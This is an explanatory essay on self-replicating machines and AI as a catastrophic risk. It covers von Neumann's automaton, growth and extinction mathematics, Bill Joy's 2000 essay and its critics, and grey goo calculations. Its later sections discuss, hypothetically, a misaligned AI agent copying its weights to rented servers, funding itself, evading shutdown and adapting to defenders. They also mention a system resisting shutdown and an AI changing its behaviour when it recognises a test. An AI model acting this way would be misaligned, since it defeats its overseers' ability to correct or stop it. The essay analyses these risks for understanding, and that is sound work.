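# Self-replicating machines and artificial intelligence as a catastrophic risk

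## What replication and autonomy each add to a failure

A self-replicating machine, or replicator, is a machine or program that makes working copies of itself, which can make further copies. Living cells are the natural model. Computer viruses are the most common artificial example, and engineers have drawn up plans for factories and space probes that would copy themselves using metal and rock. The theory goes back to the late 1940s, when the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could build another machine as complicated as itself. Because replicators multiply without anyone adding to them, enthusiasts see them as a way to build a great deal from a small start, while critics worry about losing control of them.

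Artificial intelligence adds a second property, autonomy, which is the ability to choose and carry out steps towards a goal, and to get round obstacles, without human direction. Some researchers argue that a misaligned AI system, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, is far more dangerous with both properties than with either alone.

Autonomy in this sense describes a system's behaviour. Grey and Segerie (2025) define the closely related word "agency" similarly in their textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*. By their definition, a chess program has agency if it keeps working towards checkmate whatever its opponent plays, regardless of whether it "wants" to win.

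### Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton

Von Neumann presented his design in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, which Arthur Burks later edited as part of *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*. He began with two observations that each seem obvious but contradict each other. Organisms produce organisms as complicated as themselves and, over evolutionary time, more complicated ones, while machines seem to produce only things simpler than themselves. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and a machine that builds an object must contain a full description of the object plus rules for assembling it, so it should always be more complicated than the object. If that were a law, each generation of machines would be simpler than the last, until the machines could no longer reproduce.

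His way out was an imaginary machine floating among an unlimited supply of simple parts, such as girders, switches, a "muscle" that contracts, and organs that weld and cut. The machine has four components:

- a constructor, A, which reads the description of any machine and builds that machine from the floating parts, using up the description as it goes;
- a copier, B, which duplicates a description without acting on it;
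- a controller, C, which switches A and B on in the right order;
- a description, in a binary code, of A, B and C together.

In each cycle, the controller starts the copier, which makes two copies of the description. The controller then starts the constructor, which uses up one copy to build a new constructor, copier and controller. Finally, the controller attaches the other copy to the new machine and releases it. The parent keeps its original description, so both machines can repeat the cycle.

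The machine copies its description mechanically, as a string of marks, without interpreting them. This avoids an infinite regress. If the machine had to build the description by following instructions, the description would have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, without end. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field, call this double use of the description, as instructions to carry out and as marks to copy, the key to avoiding the paradox of self-reference. It also answers the argument that machines can only build things simpler than themselves. The constructor is a general tool that stays the same size whatever it builds, because the detail of the product is in the description, and the offspring receives a complete copy of that description. Biologists later found much the same arrangement in cells, where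 ribosomes translate genetic information into proteins and polymerase enzymes copy the DNA.

This is a proof about organisation. Von Neumann took the parts as given and set the energy supply aside, and he admitted that this had "thrown half of the problem out the window", perhaps the more important half. He also guessed that a machine would need millions of elementary parts before it could build its equal or better. Above that threshold, he said, synthesis could become "explosive", by which he meant growth in complexity from one generation to the next, not growth in numbers.

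The lectures briefly discuss errors in the machine's description. Suppose the description also covers a further unit, D, which can be any machine and plays no part in the copying. A random change to the description of A, B or C will usually leave the offspring unable to reproduce, but a change to the description of D leaves the copying intact, and every later generation carries the altered D. A misaligned goal would plausibly be an error of the second kind. It need not interfere with copying, so copying would not remove it.

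The design doesn't require autonomy either. The machine follows a fixed sequence and cannot look for a substitute when a part is missing.

### Closure

Unlike the machine in the thought experiment, a real self-replicating machine has to find or make its parts. Closure is the share of its own parts, materials, energy and information that a machine can obtain or make without outside supply. Freitas and Merkle divide the problem into matter, energy and information, asking whether the system can work matter in all the ways its construction requires, generate enough energy in the right forms, and control the whole process. They see no logical barrier to full closure. For matter and energy, they cite the factories of the United States, which together can make more factories. For information, they cite computer viruses, which already copy themselves without anyone directing them.

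A system that cannot make all its own parts needs what engineers call "vitamin parts", after the human body, which can reproduce but cannot make its own vitamin C. Microchips top most lists of these parts, because it takes many tons of equipment to produce a few ounces of them. The issue became practical in the design for a self-replicating lunar factory in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the proceedings of a NASA summer study. A fully closed factory, which needs no vitamin parts, still takes in ore and sunlight, but it collects them itself.

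Something can be a replicator even if its closure is low. Freitas and Merkle, in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, reject the idea that a "real" replicator has to start from disordered raw material. A worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer without human help, manufactures nothing. Its closure in matter and energy is zero, but it still spreads because its surroundings already contain the computers and power it needs.

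Knowing a system's closure mainly helps a defender find ways to stop it. A factory on the Moon that depends on chips from Earth stops when the shipments stop. A program that runs on other people's computers also depends on an outside supply, but cutting it off means switching off or securing machines that their owners want to keep running.

### A failure that stays put and a failure that grows

Most failures are contained, meaning that they harm only the failed units and what those units touch, and the harm ends when someone switches the units off. Total harm is roughly the number of failed units times the harm each one does. If a braking fault in 10,000 cars does $2,000 of damage per car, the total is $20 million, and a recall that reaches half the cars before the damage happens prevents half of it. Contained failures can still be very large. Grey and Segerie count car crashes, biased hiring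 systems and regional power cuts among the local harms of AI, which they say can affect anywhere from thousands to hundreds of thousands of people. But in a contained failure, the number of units is fixed. Bill Joy, the computer scientist whose 2000 essay made replicators a public worry, contrasted them with a bomb, which goes off only once.

Replication makes the number of units grow, and two quantities describe this growth. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of working copies that one copy produces before it is destroyed or stops. A population can grow when R is above 1. The doubling time is how long the population takes to double.

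Suppose the number of copies doubles every three days, a figure chosen for easy arithmetic. If nothing gets in the way, one copy becomes about a thousand in 30 days, about a million in 60, and about a billion in 90. Each week of delay in responding leaves about five times as many copies to deal with.

Now let defenders start removing copies. A population that doubles in three days multiplies by the cube root of 2, about 1.26, every day. To hold it level they must cut it each day by the fraction that cancels this growth:

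1 − 1/1.26 ≈ 0.21

So they have to remove about 21 percent of all copies every day just to keep the population from growing. If they remove 15 percent a day, it still doubles about every ten days. If they double that effort and remove 30 percent a day, it halves every five or six days, and a million copies fall to about one in a little under four months.

Stopping early also lets the population recover. If defenders destroy 99.9 percent of the copies and then stop, a contained failure would be left with only a thousandth of its harm. But when the survivors can replicate, they need only about ten doublings to multiply a thousandfold. At three days per doubling, the population returns to its original size in about 30 days.

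These calculations assume that defenders destroy copies at random, that the survivors keep replicating at the same rate, and that all of them have enough space and material. The doubling time already accounts for copies that fail on their own, so the 21 percent is in addition to those losses.

R and the doubling time measure different things, and neither determines the other. *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?* relates them through the time between one generation and the next. If each copy makes new ones at a steady rate and faces a steady risk of being lost, a population with an R of 1.5 doubles in three days when a copy lasts 2.2 days on average and makes a new one about every 1.4 days. If a copy lasts 30 days and R is still 1.5, doubling takes about six weeks. R determines whether the population grows, but for a given R, people have longer to respond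 when generations are longer. In the faster case, removing 21 percent of copies a day on top of ordinary losses lowers R from 1.5 to 1, which keeps the population level.

### Limits to growth

No population doubles for ever. Freitas and Merkle list the conditions for continuous exponential growth: abundant material, energy and information; somewhere for waste and products to go; no geometric constraint on where replicators sit or how they move; and no excessive deaths, predators or other outside checks. When one of these conditions fails, growth becomes slower than exponential or stops. Geometry alone can slow it. Identical units packed side by side on a flat surface can double for only a few generations before their neighbours block them. After that, only the units at the edge have room to copy, so the total grows with the square of time.

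The usual way to model scarcity is the logistic equation, in which growth slows as the population N nears a ceiling K, the largest number the environment can support. With a term added for defenders, it reads:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K) − dN

Here r is the growth rate with ample resources and no defenders, and d is the rate at which defenders remove copies. The population shrinks to zero if d is larger than r, and otherwise settles at K(1 − d/r). Removing copies at half the threshold rate therefore halves the eventual population, but that could still be very large if K is the number of vulnerable computers in the world.

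Defenders can also change the environment instead of the copies, for example by vaccinating people against a disease or patching software against a computer worm. In epidemic models, vaccinating people at random rules out a major outbreak once the protected share reaches 1 − 1/R. *The relationships between message passing, pairwise, Kermack–McKendrick and stochastic SIR epidemic models* derives this threshold for contacts on a network. The threshold is one third of hosts at an R of 1.5 and three quarters at an R of 4.

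### Why a single escape usually dies out, and ten usually do not

A population with R above 1 grows on average, but the average is misleading when there are only a few copies. The first copy may crash, or someone may delete it, before it makes a second. Epidemiologists long ago faced the same problem with single infected travellers. The basic result takes only a few lines to derive, and *Quantum-Like Approaches Unveil the Intrinsic Limits of Predictability in Compartmental Models* traces it to a 1955 paper by Whittle.

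Keep the assumption of steady copying and a steady risk of loss. The number of offspring per copy then follows what statisticians call a geometric distribution: none is the likeliest number, and each larger number is less likely than the one before. The next thing to happen to any copy is either that it makes another, with probability R/(R + 1), or that it is lost, with probability 1/(R + 1). Call q the chance that the whole line descending from one copy dies out. If the copy is lost first, the line is finished. If it makes another first, there are two copies, and both of their lines must die out, which has probability q². So:

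q = 1/(R + 1) + q² × R/(R + 1)

The solutions are q = 1 and q = 1/R, and when R is above 1 the correct one is 1/R. At an R of 1.5, a single escape dies out two times in three. If n escapes do not affect one another, the probability that they all die out is (1/R)ⁿ. For ten escapes that is (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7 percent, so the chance that at least one takes hold is more than 98 percent. A developer who has seen two or three escapes die out has learned little about what the tenth will do.

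By the same formula, the 30-day rebound depends on how many copies survive. If defenders cut a million copies to a thousand, the survivors are practically certain to recover, but if they cut a thousand to one, that copy and its descendants have a two-in-three chance of dying out without further action by defenders.

These numbers depend on the assumed distribution of offspring per copy. The factor 1/R applies to the geometric distribution. *Risk factors for the evolutionary emergence of pathogens* sets out a general method for other distributions, which gives quite different answers at the same R of 1.5. If every copy has equal prospects and the number of offspring follows a Poisson distribution, the chance of dying out falls from 67 percent to about 42 percent. If a few copies do nearly all the copying, as "superspreaders" cause most infections in some epidemics, the chance can pass 90 percent,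 and ten escapes might then all fail about half the time.

The assumption of independence is even less reliable, at least for software. *Will an outbreak exceed available resources for control?* (Thompson, Gilligan and Cunniffe, 2020) states it as a condition of the formula, along with a large supply of susceptible hosts. Ten copies of one program share the same weaknesses, so a security product that catches the first may well catch the other nine, and the chance that all ten fail moves back up towards two in three.

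Thompson and colleagues caution that "taking hold" can mean either growing large or exceeding the authorities' capacity to respond. In their simulation of a population of 1,000 with an R of 2, virtually every outbreak infected either 20 hosts or fewer, or between 700 and 860. A line that survives its risky first stage usually becomes large, but whether the authorities can cope with it depends on how many hospital beds, or security engineers, are available.

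### Replication without autonomy, and autonomy without replication

Suppose a bank's loan-scoring model wrongly turns down applicants. The model neither copies itself nor acts on its own. It may harm many people, but the bank can end the harm by taking it offline.

The Morris worm, which spread across the early internet in 1988, copied itself but could not devise a new method when an old one stopped working. Every copy of a replicator without autonomy relies on the same few methods, so a defence against one copy works against all of them. Such replicators can still do severe harm, as smallpox did without any ability to plan.

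For autonomy without replication, Grey and Segerie imagine a system that manages a company's supply chain. It lines up backup suppliers, holds on to its own computing resources, and resists a shutdown at a busy moment because downtime would get in the way of its objective. If its goals are wrong, it may be awkward to correct. Still, there is one of it, in a known place, and whoever reaches the power switch has dealt with it. (A single system could do catastrophic damage if it were capable enough, or if someone had put it in charge of something like a power grid. Copying is one route to a large harm and not the only one.)

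The case that worries people combines replication and autonomy. A misaligned AI agent, which is an AI model joined to software that lets it take actions over many steps, could copy its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) onto rented servers and earn money to pay the rent. If the operators shut down one server, the agents on the others would keep running and could change what they do in response. The two properties reinforce each other because the agents can act to keep their copies running, and the remaining copies can keep acting after any single shutdown.

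### What autonomy could change in the equations

Autonomy could change the values that go into the equations above, but it adds no new term. Some of those changes matter more than others.

An autonomous system might find new resources, for instance by learning to run on kinds of computer that its developers never tried. That raises K, the ceiling on the population. A tenfold rise in K means ten times as many copies in the end, but with a three-day doubling time, the population needs only ten more days to reach the new ceiling. Until the population gets near the old ceiling, the rise makes almost no difference to the number of copies defenders have to remove.

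Repairing faults has an earlier effect. In the worked example, a copy lasts 2.2 days on average. If copies could repair themselves and last twice as long, but copied no faster, R would double from 1.5 to 3 and the doubling time would fall from three days to one and a half. Defenders would then have to remove 37 percent of copies a day to keep the number from growing, up from 21 percent. The chance that a single escape dies out would fall from two in three to one in three.

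Adapting to countermeasures may matter most, because it reduces d, the only quantity in the equation that the defenders control. Suppose they begin by removing 30 percent of copies a day, well above the 21 percent needed to shrink the population, and their methods lose a tenth of their effect each week as the copies find ways around them. The population shrinks for about three and a half weeks, to roughly a quarter of its starting size. Then removal falls below 21 percent and the population grows again, even though the defenders are working as hard as before.

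Replicators without autonomy can also adapt, through selection. Grey and Segerie expect AI copies that evade detection better or earn more money to outlast the rest. Selection needs variation, however, and von Neumann observed that a random change to a replicator is most probably lethal. An autonomous copy could study what had shut the others down and change its own methods within a single generation, without waiting for a beneficial random change. This is the best reason to think that replication and autonomy together add more to a failure than the sum of what each adds alone, but it assumes that the system would be capable enough to do this.

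Autonomy can also limit a system's spread. A simple worm can be tiny and run almost anywhere, while a large AI model needs powerful hardware, so its K includes only the machines that can run it. Activity that brings in money or new servers also leaves traces, which could make copies easier to find and raise d. Grey and Segerie nonetheless hold that shutting down servers becomes ineffective once an AI system replicates reliably, which in the terms used here means that defenders could not keep d above r. They estimate neither rate in that passage, and combining replication with autonomy does not by itself determine which would be larger.

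## Bill Joy's argument of 2000 and the replies to it

In April 2000 *Wired* magazine published Bill Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us*, a long personal essay about robots, engineered organisms and molecule-sized machines. Joy was co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, and he had developed the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. He called for "relinquishment", by which he meant that people should stop developing some technologies and stop pursuing some of the knowledge behind them, mainly because those technologies could copy themselves.

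### The argument step by step

Joy begins by writing that a bomb goes off once, but one robot can become many. This comparison is loose, since a factory can turn out any number of bombs. He drew it more carefully in an interview with Casey Walker. A flu virus takes over part of a person's body and directs its own copying, while bombs need factory workers to build them and someone else to set them off. Enough people refusing to cooperate would therefore end a bombing campaign but not an epidemic.

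Joy is concerned with copying that damages the physical world, so he sets aside replication inside computers. After 25 years of work largely on networks, he knew that messages could multiply out of control, but he judged that at worst they would disable a machine or a network. This exclusion is harder to defend now, because the AI systems that worry people are programs, and power grids and hospitals depend on networked computers.

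Nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons tended to require large programmes. Joy expected the new technologies to need no large facilities or rare materials, so that individuals or small groups could use them with knowledge alone. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Replication also matters here because an attacker who can make one working copy doesn't need a factory to make the rest. Replication doesn't make the first copy easier to build, though, and building that copy may be nearly all the work for a molecular machine.

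Joy also saw little that would stop these technologies. Companies were developing them for profit, and each advance looked sensible by itself. He thought self-replication might come as suddenly as the cloning of a mammal had, without the large and difficult last step that the first atomic bomb had needed.

Joy thought that if people moved into space, the problem might well follow them there. He rejected defensive shields as too dangerous. The only option he found realistic was relinquishment, and his precedent was the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons. As he tells it, officials had realised that such weapons take enormous effort to create, but that rogue states and terrorists could then easily copy them. He wanted something similar for the new fields, with inspection of physical sites and of cyberspace, and a code of ethics under which scientists would report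 violations even at great personal sacrifice.

The American renunciation of biological weapons is a weaker precedent than Joy made it sound. The United States gave up the weapons but kept the science of microbiology, while Joy proposed to limit the science itself. He also admitted that the new fields do not divide clearly into commercial and military uses, which makes violations harder to spot. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons but secretly continued a large programme for years.

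### Where machine intelligence enters

Much of the essay's argument does not depend on intelligent machines. Joy feared that nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of molecules, could produce "grey goo", a hypothetical mass of tiny replicators that consumes the living world to make more of itself. He thought a simple laboratory accident could start it. He also feared that genetic engineering could produce a "White Plague", named after a novel in which a molecular biologist takes revenge by releasing a disease. The plague spreads by replicating and involves no intelligence other than the biologist's.

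Joy thought that growth in computing power could make an intelligent robot possible by 2030, and that it would then be "only a small step to a robot species", meaning robots that make evolved copies of themselves. In this scenario, the robots would be superior to people because of their intelligence, and replication would increase their numbers. Joy took from the roboticist Hans Moravec the idea that superior robots would compete with people for matter, energy and space, and would displace them much as mammals from North America displaced most of South America's marsupials.

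Joy overlooks the problem of closure when he calls this a "small step". To build another robot, an intelligent robot would need mines, chip plants and assembly lines, or control of the ones that people run. The step is much smaller for an intelligent program, which needs only another suitable computer to copy itself, but Joy had already dismissed copying inside computers as a nuisance.

The essay also describes a danger from intelligent machines that neither copy themselves nor resist people. Joy quotes a long passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose argument he felt he had to confront even though Kaczynski's bombs had killed three people. In the passage, people hand one decision after another to machines because the machines decide better. Eventually society becomes too complicated for people to run, and switching the machines off "would amount to suicide".

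Of these dangers, Joy gave the most weight to destructive self-replication, which The Register also took to be his main concern in *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000). He did not work out what intelligence would add to replication, such as helping copies evade people trying to remove them. The robot species he warned about would be both intelligent and self-replicating, but his argument that it would be dangerous mostly concerns competition for resources.

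Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, doubted that the robots Joy warned about would ever exist. The Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy* quotes his objection that faster chips do not make machines smarter, "let alone lead to self-replication". He added that people cannot agree even in hindsight on whether cars did more good than harm, so they cannot judge in advance which technologies to give up. He preferred to wait and see whether the dangers were real. This is sensible for cars but riskier for replicators, because the first clear evidence of danger might be an outbreak.

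### Whether a ban would make people safer

Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher, responded to Joy at a Stanford symposium on 1 April 2000. The fullest version of his reply is in the 2004 book he wrote with Robert Freitas. Freitas and Merkle argue that relinquishment would make the world more dangerous. They say a ban would fail because no one can block every group forever. Responsible groups would obey it and stop working on defences while others carried on, so nobody would be able to stop a dangerous replicator when one appeared.

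They support this with an example from the law professor Glenn Reynolds. In 1875 Britain barred private experiments with explosives and rockets, and as a result, he says, German missiles later fell on London "rather than the other way around". The example is a poor match for Joy's proposal, because Britain restricted its own citizens but Joy wanted an international regime with inspections. It does illustrate what can happen if some countries stay out of such a regime.

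The argument also assumes that defenders can do their research without helping attackers. Joy would have doubted this, since he wrote that ideas, unlike uranium, need no mining or refining and that people can copy them freely. Someone who works out how to destroy a replicator has probably learned much about how to build one. Whether a head start for the careful groups is worth the risk of helping attackers depends on how much harder attack is than defence, and in 2000 nobody could measure the difficulty of either.

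Freitas and Merkle did not oppose every ban. In 2000, Freitas had called for an immediate international moratorium on non-biological replicators that forage for their own materials, but not on software simulations. Their model is the regulation of explosives, under which anyone may buy a highway flare, only the military may hold high-yield plastic explosives, and treaties limit nuclear weapons to a handful of states. They argue that a factory built from molecular machinery could deliver most of the promised benefits without being able to move about, live off natural materials or mutate. *Molecular Manufacturing* (Freitas, 2006), a later version of the same reply, adds that accidents with new technologies are a smaller problem than deliberate abuse, and recommends better monitoring and defences prepared in advance.

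Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, took a similar position. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, he accepts that the dangers are feasible, including that every college biotechnology laboratory could one day create self-replicating pathogens, but he rejects giving up whole fields such as nanotechnology. Elsewhere he endorsed the narrower step of relinquishing machines that can replicate in the natural environment.

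Joy and these critics agreed that some things should not be built, but disagreed about how much else had to be given up. A narrow ban gives up less and is easier to defend politically, but it lets people learn nearly everything they would need to break it. By late 2003 Joy was talking about doing whatever was possible to "give the good guys a head start", which Freitas and Merkle treat as an admission that they had been right.

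### Joy's answer to a protective shield

Eric Drexler, whose 1986 book *Engines of Creation* introduced many readers to nanotechnology, proposed defending against runaway replicators with an active shield of molecular machines that would work as an immune system for the biosphere. Joy replied that nothing could prevent such a shield from developing an autoimmune disorder and attacking the biosphere. When Freitas later calculated that countermeasures should be feasible, though only with significant effort, Joy called the shield "so outlandishly dangerous that I can't imagine we would attempt to deploy it".

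The worry is reasonable because a shield that covers the planet and acts without waiting for orders would have about the same reach as the threat it guards against. A design fault in the shield would therefore not stay local either.

Joy's other argument against shields is weaker. He compared them with the Reagan administration's proposed missile defence and quoted the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke. Clarke thought local defences might let through "only" a few percent of missiles, but he considered a national umbrella nonsense. A missile defence has a few minutes to stop each warhead, and the ones it misses explode. Defenders against a replicator can miss many copies on any given day and still stop it, as long as they start early and remove copies faster than the rest multiply.

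### Forecasts, society and the environment

John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, replied within weeks. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (Brown and Duguid, 2000), they accused futurists of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if every step after the first were trivial. They expanded the reply the following year in *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001), using nuclear power as their main example. In 1940 a physicist at Caltech predicted that uranium would heat and light every home and that a reactor the size of a typewriter would power cars. As late as 1974, experts expected the United States to have about 4,000 nuclear plants by the end of the century, but it had about 100. Protest, regulation, engineering trouble and competing fuels had limited construction, and forecasts that considered only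 the technology had left these factors out.

They saw the same thing happening to genetically modified food, which had looked unstoppable in the late 1990s. The company that licensed StarLink, a modified corn, earned less than $1 million from it, then faced costs of hundreds of millions when it contaminated other crops. This shows that society can punish a careless release, though in this case it did so only after the contamination had happened.

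Brown and Duguid's record on the technologies is mixed. Joy thought a breakthrough in assemblers, machines that build things molecule by molecule, was quite likely within 20 years. Brown and Duguid replied that nobody had a detailed route from simulation to a working system, and no one has yet built a general-purpose assembler. But they also wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with the language or learning ability of a five-year-old. They cited a robotics conference where experts, asked to rate from zero to five the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings, settled on zero. Language models have since made the claim about five-year-olds out of date, at least for language, and the experts' rating now looks much less safe.

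On replication, Brown and Duguid cite Thomas Malthus, the economist who argued that population would outgrow food. A population that doubles every 25 years becomes 256 times larger in two centuries, and Malthus expected food production to grow only nine-fold in that time. In fact the world's population grew about six-fold, and food production kept pace. They add that the mistaken forecast did harm by giving nineteenth-century governments a rationale for repressive poor laws. This warning applies to Joy's proposal too, because he conceded that the inspections he wanted would take away some privacy and freedom.

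Malthus's forecast shows how extrapolation fails, but it applies less well to replicators. Population growth slowed partly because people chose to have smaller families. A grey goo machine or a virus could not choose to reproduce less, so something external would have to limit its spread.

Brown and Duguid's stronger argument is that replication depends on surroundings, which people can change. They describe a tropical seaweed that escaped from aquarium outlet pipes and spread across the sea floor off France and California. It spread because the conditions were favourable, it had no predators there, and the native seaweeds it smothered could not organise against it. People can organise against a replicator by washing their hands, tracking infections, sharing antivirus software and disconnecting computers from networks. Brown and Duguid expect new artificial replicators to start out weak and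 to need special conditions that their makers control.

That seems right for machines, since engineers would have to work to make them copy themselves at all. It is less convincing for an engineered virus, which could start from a natural one that already spreads well. For a program, suitable computers might already exist all over the world. Their owners can disconnect them only if they don't depend on them, and this is the dependence Kaczynski described.

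Brown and Duguid also assume that society has time. Their examples of institutions responding to a challenge, from American reform movements around 1900 to the nuclear agencies of the 1950s, took years to have an effect. There would be time for such a response if a replicator had a doubling time of months, but if it doubled in days, the institutions would have to exist already. They indirectly acknowledge this when they write that warnings such as Joy's can help prevent the predicted disaster. If so, a warning was not necessarily exaggerated just because the disaster never happened.

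### Local harm and harm that spreads

People usually make technologies safe by letting them fail and fixing what went wrong. Joy's case depends on the claim that this can't be done with replicators, because by the time people did the right thing, it might be too late.

The risk theorist Nassim Nicholas Taleb and his co-authors give this idea a more formal basis in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014). They separate harm that stays local from harm that propagates and becomes widespread and irreversible. For local harm, they recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis, since the damage from a miscalculation is limited and people learn from it. Where harm could spread until it causes "ruin", such as the extinction of humanity, they would forbid the action unless its safety is nearly certain, and they put the burden of proof on whoever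 proposes it.

By this test, a nuclear power station is acceptable in principle. A meltdown can be terrible, but its effects are mostly regional and engineers have studied them for decades. The authors would still worry about nuclear energy on a very large scale. Modified crops fail the test because they can crossbreed with wild plants, after which nobody can separate the two. Grist, in *Dealing with the rational fear about GMOs and global catastrophe*, explains the problem in Joy's terms, saying that the crops replicate themselves and people do not fully control them.

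Two pieces of mathematics support the rule. If an action carries a probability p of ruin each time, the chance of ruin after n independent repetitions is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each repetition carries a one in ten thousand chance of ruin, the cumulative chance is about 10 percent after a thousand repetitions, 63 percent after ten thousand and 99 percent after fifty thousand. A risk that looks reasonable when taken once therefore makes ruin nearly certain when taken often enough. The authors also treat ruin as an infinite loss, so any probability of it above zero makes the expected loss infinite, which outweighs every finite benefit.

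Neither piece of reasoning settles the matter. The first assumes that p stays the same. If people learned enough from each attempt to halve the risk of the next, the total risk would never exceed about one in five thousand, however many attempts they made. The second also counts against a ban if Freitas and Merkle are right that a ban could leave the world defenceless. Both choices would then carry some probability of an infinite loss, and people would still have to compare those probabilities.

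Taleb and colleagues partly answer this by preferring to remove a danger rather than add a remedy, since remedies bring dangers of their own. This supports Joy's objection to the shield. They also favor barriers that stop harm from spreading, which is closer to Brown and Duguid's advice about changing the environment. The New England Complex Systems Institute's *Response to review by Trevor Charles re precautionary principle* argues more generally that harm spreads through connected components, so boundaries have to keep it local.

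### Why most replicators are manageable

The obvious objection is that nearly all things that reproduce are manageable. Farmers breed wheat and cattle, and brewers grow yeast. Potatoes and tomatoes reached the Old World from the Americas without causing an environmental disaster. Critics with a background in biology raised this objection. A reviewer for The NESS (2014), a sceptics' website, found the paper mathematically rigorous but too absolute and biologically naive, and the Parrott Lab, a plant-science group at the University of Georgia, complained that it ignored biological constraints.

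Taleb and colleagues anticipated the potato as an example of a harmless introduction. They reply that if it had damaged its surroundings, the damage would have stopped it from spreading. But invasive plants often damage their surroundings and keep spreading, as the aquarium seaweed did. Their better reply is that surviving many rounds of Russian roulette does not make the next one safe, so a list of harmless introductions proves little.

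If a thousand comparable introductions have caused no global disaster, however, the risk per introduction is probably below about 0.3 percent. At 0.3 percent, another thousand introductions would still very likely cause at least one such disaster. A longer record would be stronger evidence, and the authors rely on one themselves when they argue that natural variation is safe because the Earth has survived trillions of instances of it. The main disagreement is over whether a new replicator is similar enough to earlier ones for their record to apply. That record probably applies to a slightly altered potato, but no record exists for a machine that digests living matter.

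To get from "it reproduces" to "no trial and error is allowed", then, one needs more than reproduction. At least these further things have to be true:

- The replicator can sustain itself in the open, with a reproduction number above 1. Maize reproduces, but it barely survives without farmers to plant it.
- No barrier confines it. Oceans, deserts and differences of climate stop many species.
- It spreads faster than people can notice it and respond.
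- The damage is grave and permanent once it has spread. The seaweed harmed other seaweeds and threatened no human lives.
- People cannot learn what they need from safer trials.

Autonomy can help a replicator sustain itself in the open and outlast countermeasures, but how severe the damage is depends on what the system does with its copies, and therefore on its goals.

The need for safer trials is the easiest of these to overlook. Molecular biologists have altered replicating organisms since the 1970s, learning by trial and error inside containment. The US National Institutes of Health set rules for this work that later served as a model for nanotechnology guidelines. Joy's argument is strongest against trials in the open, where a failure could spread. A contained trial can still mislead, because a replicator may behave differently outside, and an AI system able to recognise a test might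 deliberately change its behaviour.

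## Grey goo: the scenario, the calculations and the retreat from it

The idea of a machine that digests living matter comes from Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, where he warned that assemblers, which build things molecule by molecule, might copy themselves, escape and consume the biosphere. Robert Freitas later calculated how fast escaped replicators could spread and how much warning people would have. By 2004, Drexler was arguing that nobody needed to build such machines.

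### A replicator in a bottle

Freitas and Merkle reprint Drexler's description of an assembler as a box with a stubby robot arm about a hundred atoms long. A reader behind the box follows a tape, a long molecule whose bumps code for the arm's movements. Conveyors bring molecules for the arm to attach and other molecules to power the motors. The layout resembles von Neumann's, with the tape as the description and the arm as the constructor.

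Drexler estimated how long a replicator would take to copy itself by counting its atoms. A box and arm would need about a million atoms. A replicator would need several of these, plus tape readers, chemical processors and a simple computer of roughly 100 million atoms. The total was less than 150 million, which he raised to a billion to allow for error. He assumed a working speed of a million atoms per second, based on fast enzymes, which process molecules at nearly that rate. At that speed, copying a billion atoms would take 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, roughly the time a bacterium takes to replicate in good conditions.

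He then imagined one replicator floating in a bottle of chemicals. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, so working alone it would make 36 copies. But the copies make copies too, so the population doubles 36 times:

2³⁶ = 68,719,476,736

If they are mostly carbon, these 69 billion replicators weigh only a milligram or two. In less than a day, they would weigh a ton. Drexler calculated that they would outweigh the Earth in under two days, but pointed out that the bottle would have run dry long before then.

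The example leaves out nearly everything that would limit growth outside the bottle. The replicators do not have to find raw materials or break them down, because somebody has supplied the right chemicals. None of them fails, and they never overheat or run out of room. At least one early retelling omitted the bottle. Compute! (1987), a home-computer magazine, said that the replicator would build its copies "using air or mud", which would require a far more capable machine.

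The doubling also assumes that every copy starts building the moment it is finished. Freitas and Merkle note that growth is much slower if copies need time to mature. If each new replicator had to wait one 1,000-second cycle before starting work, ten hours would produce about 39 million of them instead of 69 billion. The population would still reach 69 billion between four and five hours later.

Elsewhere in the book, Drexler described machines that could live in the open. He wrote that tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". The calculation for machines replicating in a bottle cannot support that claim, because a bottle lacks the obstacles such machines would face in the open.

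### How fast replicators could consume the biosphere

Freitas wrote *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* in April 2000, just after Joy's essay appeared, and described it as a first effort to quantify the danger. "Ecophagy" is his word for eating an ecosystem.

He began with the smallest replicator that he thought could live on every kind of living matter. It would have about 70 million atoms and might copy itself in 100 seconds, ten times faster than Drexler's, because it would be smaller and would build nothing except itself. He put the mass of the biosphere at 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms. About 23 percent of that is carbon, enough for roughly 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of diamond-like machines. Getting there from a single replicator takes about 109 doublings, or three hours at 100 seconds each. (Freitas's own formula lets the parts of an unfinished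 copy begin work at once, and gives a little over two hours.)

The rest of his analysis looks for things that would slow this down.

Replicators without strong engines would have to drift to their food on the wind. At the average wind speed of about 10 metres per second, they would need about a month to cover the planet from one release. The time falls with the square root of the number of evenly spaced release sites, so 10,000 sites would cut it to six hours and a million to 40 minutes. Wind speed therefore limits an accident in one laboratory much more than it limits an attacker who scatters replicators from aircraft.

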